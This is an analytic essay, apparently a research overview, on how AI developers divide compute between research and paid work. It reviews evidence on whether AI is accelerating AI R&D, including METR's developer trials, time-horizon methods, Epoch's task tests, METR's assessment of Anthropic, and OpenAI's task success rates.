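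The split between research and ordinary work depends on the number of AI workers. With only 20,000, the developer would use all of them for research, since even the last would be worth $100,000 there. With 200,000, it would use 42,500, or 21%, for research and the rest for ordinary work. So under the same assumptions about the value of each kind of work, the first copies would all do research, but most copies would do ordinary work once there were enough of them.

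Changing one assumption at a time gives these results, again for 100,000 AI workers:

| Change | In research | Rented out |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| A price war cuts the revenue from each rented AI worker by $40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| A close race makes each AI researcher worth $60,000 more | 45,000 | 55,000 |
| Discoveries leak, making each AI researcher worth $60,000 less | 15,000 | 85,000 |
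| The developer must earn $6.4 billion a year to pay its bills | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| The value of extra AI researchers falls twice as fast | 16,000 | 84,000 |

Competition can push developers to use more of their AI for research or more of it for ordinary work. A race to build the best model favours research, and so does a price war, because lower prices make renting out AI less profitable. But a developer gains little from its discoveries if rivals quickly learn about them. It might also have to sell a model earlier than it wanted to avoid losing customers, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

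The need for revenue favours ordinary work. In the original example, the developer earns about $5.8 billion a year from its customers. If it needs $6.4 billion, it has to rent out another 10,000 AI workers, even though the last of them would have been worth $40,000 a year more doing research. Investors can reduce this need by lending the developer money or buying its shares, and they will probably do so for longer if they expect the research to pay off. When they stop, the developer has to cut research.

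The last row assumes that AI researchers are a poor substitute for computing power. The first few are still very useful, but there is soon too little computing power to run experiments for more of them. Erdil and Barnett expect this bottleneck, and here it nearly halves the number of AI workers in research.

### Research doesn't only need researchers

The example leaves out a third use for chips, which is running experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* centres its argument on this use. It guesses very roughly that an AI company might spend 60% of its computing power on serving customers, 30% on training its next model and 10% on experiments. Computing power for AI researchers would have to come from one of these. If experiments are the bottleneck in research, the magazine argues, a company should run no AI researchers until their ideas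 are better than those of its best people.

That argument goes too far. AI researchers can also write code and catch bugs before they ruin expensive experiments, so a modest number could pay for themselves without having any original ideas. But it is a good argument against the idea that a company would fill all its data centres with AI researchers.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made a more detailed guess for *AI 2027*. It shows how the leading company might divide its computing power if it races towards superintelligence:

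| Use | 2024 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls these figures a best guess, not an informed forecast. AI researchers take only 6%, even though the scenario is about automated research. Dean expects that running more of them would leave too little computing power for their experiments. So if AI is a poor substitute for computing power, a developer may run fewer AI researchers and still give research a larger share of its chips.

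Another estimate of how to divide computing power between experiments and AI researchers starts from a guess quoted in Inference Magazine. A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models guessed that ten times the computing power would make the programme about five times faster, which means that speed grows as computing power raised to an exponent of about 0.7. If labour has the remaining exponent of 0.3, in a formula like the one Cotra uses, and AI does all the research, the company should use 70% of its research computing power for experiments and 30% for AI researchers. In Dean's table, AI researchers get about 15% of the computing power for those two uses. Both estimates are rough, but both give experiments most of the computing power.

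The share of computing power that goes to customers can also mislead. It falls from 33% to 13% in Dean's forecast, but the company's total computing power grows 60-fold, so customers get about 25 times as much as before. AI would be doing far more ordinary work even as the company turned towards research. A critic who looked only at the shares would conclude that research had come first, even though broad automation would be visibly under way in offices.

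A developer can't always move chips from one use to another. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, they may be unable to switch the chips used for those sales to research. Long contracts with customers could have a similar effect. A sudden rise in the value of research would then affect a developer's use of its next data centre more than its use of existing ones. Since September 2026, outsiders have been able to check guesses like Dean's against estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) of how five leading developers divide their chips.

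## Controlled trials and task tests

Whether a developer gains more from using AI for research or for accounting depends on how well AI does each job. Researchers have tried to measure this by timing people who work with and without AI, and by giving AI systems tasks to do alone.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. They listed 246 tasks they already meant to do, such as fixing bugs, in projects that most of them had worked on for years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

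The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies. The developers' mistake still matters, because much of the evidence about AI in research is people's own estimates of how much it helps them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In February 2026 it published the results for more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The last column of the table converts the change in time into a speed.

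| Developers | Time needed with AI | Confidence interval | Speed, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 times |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 times |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 times |

Some people online reported this as an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) objected in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR had not claimed this. Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

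The design stopped working because developers had come to depend on AI. More of them now refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI. The missing developers and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most, so the true speedup is probably larger than the table shows.

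Task times also became harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some said their code quality or amount of testing differed depending on whether they had AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) checks whether AI helped more on the tasks where developers had expected it to. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on those tasks, and 25% for the developer who gained most. This supports METR's view of the bias, but 12% is far smaller than the tenfold saving one developer expected on tasks they avoided. Those tasks may have been extreme cases, or the developer may have been as wrong as the developers in the first trial.

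METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models speed developers up materially. This is likely, but the trial can't measure by how much. METR has considered running shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from holding back tasks, but would make volunteers even harder to find.

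### How a time horizon is measured

METR's other main method is to let an AI agent work alone and compare the result with human times. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. The agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human times. The curve can be written as

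p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, since p is one-half when t equals h.

If h is eight hours and b is 0.8, the agent's 80% time horizon is about 85 minutes and its 99% horizon is only a minute and a half. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need a great many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. It therefore reports only the 50% and 80% horizons, though many employers would care more about the 99% horizon.

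A time horizon describes the length of tasks an AI can do, measured by how long they take people, not how long the AI can work without help. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at about a third.

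The human times also come from people who are new to the project. An eight-hour task is therefore closer to a new contractor's first day than to a day's work by someone who has known the code for years. This may be one reason AI could do well on such tests in early 2025 while slowing down METR's developers, who knew their projects well.

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026, and adds much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold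 in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the old pace.

### Why long tasks strain the method

METR has to pay a person for a week for each attempt at a week-long task, and it needs several attempts because some people fail. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest.

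The tests also had few tasks left that the best models failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, notes that in February Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. When an agent can do most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is longer than nearly all the tasks tested, so the estimate depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve. METR therefore warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

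Uncertainty about the human times matters even more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too, so the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

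The test would understate how quickly time horizons have grown if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished them faster than the other people would have. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Equal multiples of a time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, which makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looked. This matters less for today's models, because Fithian found a fairly steady relationship between task length and difficulty above 30 minutes.

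The biggest weakness of task tests is that a computer has to be able to score the result. Few week-long jobs come with complete instructions and a test of whether the work is good. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a reviewer judges the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. That probably explains part of the gap Naam found between time horizons on benchmarks and inside AI companies.

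METR's November update therefore includes some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is part of AI research, so the first result is better evidence about automating research than another coding score would be. Usefulness is a demanding standard, though, since many proposals from human researchers also turn out to be useless.

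### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Working out how much of AI research such tests cover requires a list of what AI researchers do. Economists usually use a US database of about 1,000 occupations, but its closest match to an AI researcher has only 15 very broad tasks. One of them is analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

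Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list. It divides the research cycle into six categories, which contain more than 60 tasks. One category, for example, covers running things: watching training runs and rescuing those that go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and making sure that customers can rely on the finished model. Epoch rated how far AI had automated each task by June 2026, using this scale:

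| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, with looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

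AI is much better at some parts of this work than others. According to OpenAI, in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 79% of their tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code that serves models. This suggests that monitoring belongs high on the scale, while METR's experiment suggests that designing new tests belongs near the bottom. Epoch also split up tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to test a training recipe in a larger run, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

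Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective, but hopes that a better version could become a trend to extrapolate, such as the share of tasks that AI has automated. An average rating would be a poor choice because the same average can correspond to very different gains in output. Suppose a team spends equal time on every task. If AI does half the tasks entirely and doesn't help with the others, the average is 2.5, and the team can produce at least twice as much. If AI instead helps a little with every task, so that half rate 2 and half rate 3, the average is still 2.5, but the team might save only a fifth of its time, which would raise its output by 25%.

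The list could also become outdated. AI systems might share results without writing memos, which would remove a task without anyone automating it. Epoch admits that AI might make progress by a route that doesn't resemble human research at all, and a list based on human work would miss that progress.

### Tests of ordinary paid work

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare an AI's work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, with a professional's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reported in February that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals and that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better. The effect on the economy was still small. Anson Ho, who wrote the article, attributes this gap to the need for benchmarks to be quick and repeatable, which favours tidy tasks with a clear end.

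The Remote Labor Index is much harder. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025 with 240 freelance projects, including animation, architecture and game design. People judge whether a client would accept the finished work. At its release, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, but that score is more than a year old and is weak evidence about current agents. In June 2026, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reported that agents rarely met professional standards on a new Scale AI benchmark.

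Ho also tried to automate three parts of his own job in early 2026. Claude Code rebuilt the website for Epoch's GATE model, but many of the rebuilt model's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, Ho would still rather have started over. The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which usually takes him two tedious hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to the first site but made up the footnotes.

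Epoch has since turned this idea into a regular test based on its staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job, because sometimes a person can fix the remaining problems in ten minutes and sometimes it is quicker to redo the work, as Ho found with his article.

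Agents have become much better at operating ordinary software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### Is AI further along in research or in office work?

The most direct comparison is of time horizons in both kinds of work. Ho cites METR's finding that horizons for tasks involving a visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures for software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Both were growing at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. That gap is between five and seven doublings, so office-style computer use was about three years behind.

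That figure exaggerates the gap for office work as a whole. An agent can do many office tasks with code instead of clicking through menus, and on GDPval's reports and spreadsheets AI had already caught up with professionals. But producing one good document is only part of an office job. The employee also has to find out what the client really wants, notice that last year's figures are wrong, and get the correct ones from a colleague.

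AI research has a similar divide, with AI very good at writing code for experiments and much worse at deciding which experiment should get the chips. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, and both AI researchers and office workers do plenty of each.

AI is probably further along in AI research than in most office work, as Davidson and Paleka would expect, because so much of that research is software whose results a computer can check. But the evidence is strongest for coding and weakest for research as a whole job. The test scores can't settle the comparison because they have no common scale. A time horizon in hours can't be compared with a win rate against professionals or the share of projects a client would accept. The groups also chose their tasks differently. METR's original tasks had to suit automatic scoring,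 while the Remote Labor Index used projects that freelancers had sold.

A fair test would draw research tasks and office tasks at random from real jobs, match them by length, and have each employer judge whether the work was good enough to use. Epoch's test of its own work comes closest, because its staff apply the same standards to AI as to people. But Epoch is a small research organisation and has little of the routine work done at a bank or an insurance company.

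### From single tasks to a research programme

Even a perfect test of tasks would leave AI's effect on a company's research uncertain. Suppose a project needs ten days of coding, ten days of waiting for experiments and five days of deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, the project takes 17 days instead of 25. A trial that timed only the coding would find a fivefold speedup, but the whole project would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

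A trial can also miss gains, because timing a set list of tasks doesn't measure the value of other work that people take on when they have AI. The researcher might start a second project while waiting, or run an experiment that would never have been worth coding by hand. The developers in METR's trial listed their tasks in advance, and some said they chose different kinds of task when they had agents to help.

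Taken literally, METR's second trial also implies very little acceleration. If AI made all research labour 1.22 times as productive, the trial's figure for returning developers, AI progress as a whole would be only about 5% faster by Cotra's method, with the same equal weights as before. This is a poor estimate for today because the trial was biased and the tools are old.

A company in a close race is unlikely to run the obvious experiment, which is to give AI to some research teams but not to others for several months, because that would hold back half its teams. Even if it did, the teams without AI would soon copy what the others learned, and there would be too few teams to distinguish the effect of AI from one lucky discovery.

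The results would also be hard to judge, because the value of a good research direction can take years to become clear. A grader who had seen only small experiments would have scored the transformer too low. Graders could likewise underrate an AI with unusually good research taste and overrate one that was merely good at persuading them.

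## Measurements inside AI companies

Without an experiment like that, researchers have to work from AI companies' records of how good each new model is, how many people and chips went into it, and how staff use AI. Outsiders rarely see much of this. The most detailed look so far is METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026.

### What METR found at Anthropic

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, says Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked there for eleven weeks from August 12. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount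 and AI use. The team also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR called it highly uncertain and said 1.3 or 3 times the old pace wouldn't be surprising.

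The public evidence is mostly an index of benchmark scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models that took partly different tests. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which includes models it never released. METR could place those models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to them.

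| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of its earlier progress in one year, while a pace of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the wider range comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose three successive models solve 60%, 75% and 85% of a set of tasks. The last step looks smaller than the one before, but if the newly solved tasks were much harder than the earlier ones, progress may have sped up. The scores alone can't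 show whether it did, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including those developers' models gives a misleading picture of Anthropic's models.

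Unreleased models matter a lot to these measurements. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in April, and no lasting change of pace. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of larger models, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that if extra computing power had caused the jump, later models might fall back to a slower pace. But newer unreleased models led METR to consider a lasting change more likely. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

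### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

When estimating AI's share of the speedup, only growth in staff and chips above the usual rate counts as an alternative explanation. Anthropic was already hiring people and buying chips before October 2025, and that growth helped produce the old pace of progress. Continued growth at the same rate would explain only why progress continued at that pace. METR is confident that training compute didn't grow fast enough to have caused the speedup.

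The next step is to weigh the inputs against each other. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a formula similar to Cotra's, with slightly more weight on labour:

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 20% more staff than its usual growth would have given it, and 50% more computing power for experiments. AI also makes each researcher 2.5 times as fast. Then software progress speeds up by a factor of

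1.2^0.55 × 1.5^0.45 × 2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.11 × 1.20 × 1.66 ≈ 2.2

The three factors multiply, so it makes sense to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms. Hiring gets 13%, extra chips get 23% and AI gets 64%. This overstates hiring's share, since enlarging a team helps less than speeding everyone up by the same factor.

Nobody can look up the 2.5. An analyst who can't measure AI's help directly has to estimate it as whatever the other inputs leave unexplained, so the estimate also includes every cause the analyst missed, such as a lucky discovery or a better way of organising teams. METR therefore also asked staff. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and some of the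 evidence METR used to choose between explanations isn't public.

The most specific challenge to METR's 80% figure concerns the chips that run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become much faster, it has a strong reason to give them more computing power, because otherwise they can't test all their new ideas. If AI makes researchers K times as fast and the company also gives them K times the computing power, Greenblatt's formula attributes 55% of the resulting acceleration to AI and 45% to the extra computing power. Applied to METR's 80%, that leaves 44% for AI and 36% for the extra computing power, with the other 20% due to something else. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is separate from the computing power used for experiments.

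Tadepalli assumes that each extra chip costs the company the same as the last. He admits that this is probably false, since extra chips must come from a limited supply or be taken from work for customers. According to the summary in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), AI would still account for 80% only if the cost of extra computing power rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic would then have made less than a third of the increase that would otherwise be best. Some of METR's interviews support him. One researcher said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and computing power were.

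I think the two figures partly answer different questions, though.

AI's share is 44% if one treats the extra computing power as a separate cause. But if Anthropic bought that computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is indirectly responsible for the computing power's contribution too, and METR's figure could be right in that sense. Tadepalli's split is more useful for policy because it implies, as he concludes, that a government could slow the acceleration by limiting the computing power used for research.

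### Reasons to doubt the assessment

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, but METR was able to list what was missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

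Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Brinsa reports that he accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable defence of hiding a training method, but a weaker one for hiding an overall figure for algorithmic progress, from which a rival would learn how much there is to gain but little about how to gain it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. He also backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the redacted material.

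METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used Anthropic's models for free in this work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. These facts give some reason to suspect that METR was too gentle with Anthropic, but a gentle evaluator would be unlikely to publish such an alarming conclusion.

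The share sale gives Anthropic mixed incentives. Investors might pay more for a company whose research is speeding up, which gives Anthropic a reason to exaggerate. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, so a report that the company had doubled its pace was awkward for him. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, so the incentives matter more for figures that Anthropic publishes by itself.

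Training aimed at benchmarks is a more serious problem. If Anthropic has begun to train its models harder on the kinds of task in its index, their scores will rise faster than their general ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised this possibility about Mythos Preview, whose score came from Anthropic's internal tests. METR suggested that Anthropic may tune its models less than its rivals do, but this doesn't answer the objection, because Anthropic's scores could still accelerate if it tunes its models more than it used to. METR also relied on evidence other than benchmarks, which is a better reply, but most of that evidence is redacted.

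The benchmarks are also getting too easy for the best models, which makes differences between those models hard to measure. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, in which case a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration.

Even a perfect measurement would cover only well-specified tasks. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". So the assessment is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster at work that someone can grade, but much weaker evidence of how quickly they are learning to choose a research direction.

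### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires, roughly, a doubled pace of progress with AI as a substantial cause. During 2026 the company moved from denying that it was close to saying that it had got there:

| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic, on Mythos Preview | Well short of a lasting doubling due to AI |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast |
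| August | Private version of the same report | Best estimate just below two, but plausibly above it |
| Early November | Anthropic's share prospectus | May be about to meet the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | July's models had plausibly crossed it already |
| November 6 | Cotra | Already crossed |
| November 9 | Anthropic, on Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met it, though that is uncertain |
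| November 10 | Anthropic's updated prospectus | Met, judging by expected future models |

The public and private versions of the August report caused the sharpest disagreement. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) presented this as one of several early signs of acceleration. METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR has the better argument, because an estimate so uncertain and so close to 2 doesn't establish that the speedup was below 2, even though Anthropic considered its estimate more likely to be too high than too low.

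Cotra concluded from METR's figures that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that Cotra could easily be right, but the public numbers don't quite establish it. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest that Anthropic sustained before AI helped much, and METR may have used a slow period as its baseline. The policy also requires that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, and much of METR's evidence for that is redacted.

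The two November statements are compatible because, as Zinner notes, one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Under the policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting a doubled pace before observing one. Its expectations can therefore settle whether it has met its own threshold, but not whether AI has already doubled the pace of its progress.

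Many outsiders had expected a much smaller speedup. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR and others had not expected the result, given what Anthropic had already published.

### OpenAI's count of finished tasks

*AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported that two of the leading AI companies disclosed in the same week of September 2026 that AI was increasingly building the next version of itself. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimates that when staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March.

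These are real tasks from OpenAI's own research, so they are better evidence than most benchmarks. They also show the gap Naam described between benchmarks and real work, since the best recent models can complete week-long tasks in METR's tests.

A success rate doesn't directly measure time saved. The table applies three invented assumptions to OpenAI's overall success rates and to its rates for two kinds of work: every task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's work takes 20 minutes, and a person has to redo each failed task from the beginning.

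| Tasks | Success rate | Staff hours for 100 tasks | Speed, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 264 | 1.1 times |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 195 | 1.5 times |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% | 258 | 1.2 times |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 96 | 3.1 times |

Between March and October, the time saved rose from 12% to 35%. It varies just as much between kinds of work. An agent that succeeds 25% of the time saves barely more time than it takes to check its work, while one that succeeds 80% of the time lets a person do three times as much work.

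The real savings could be larger, because an agent that can't finish a task without help may finish it after a one-line hint, or leave behind code that a person can repair. The choice of tasks could also bias the trend in either direction. As staff come to trust their agents more, they will give them harder problems, which lowers the success rate, but they will also learn which tasks agents are good at, which raises the success rate. OpenAI could separate these effects from changes in the agents' ability by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks.

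### Why staff overestimate the gain

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is much easier than using these methods, but it usually gives higher estimates. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. But the median answers for how much AI had changed the *value* of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

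METR had expected the speed figure to be higher, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in 15 minutes that would have taken five hours by hand, a 20-fold speedup. Without AI, the researcher would have settled for a plain chart, and the better one may be worth only half an hour of their time, which would make the gain in value twofold.

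Even the value figures may be too high. METR noted that its own staff gave lower answers than other respondents, and the developers in its first trial had thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. For similar reasons, METR objected to a staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report to argue that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR said the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

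METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because its own tests had shown that the model couldn't do research in important areas. It recommended surveying more people with more detailed answer options, and publishing other evidence that would give earlier warning. Readers also couldn't see much of the other evidence in Anthropic's argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

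Anthropic later reported an even larger gain in staff productivity, fourfold with Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. He thought that very unlikely.

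The figure of about 12 times that staff gave by October comes from informal Slack polls in which they voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence, and respondents may have been thinking of the tasks AI helps with most.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware pointed out that all the figures were unaudited and that Anthropic had released them days after filing to go public.

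Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the eightfold figure would imply if the new code were as good as the old. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version of his model, research output is

√(code × other work)

Researchers still spend half their time on other work, so only the code increases, and output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

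The obvious objection is that code may be a poor substitute for thinking. Surprisingly, this hardly changes the answer. If extra code were of little use without more thinking, researchers would spend less time on it, so they could have produced eight times as much only if AI had made coding enormously faster. That would free a great deal of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup would be enough. Kwa's formulas give these results:

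| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

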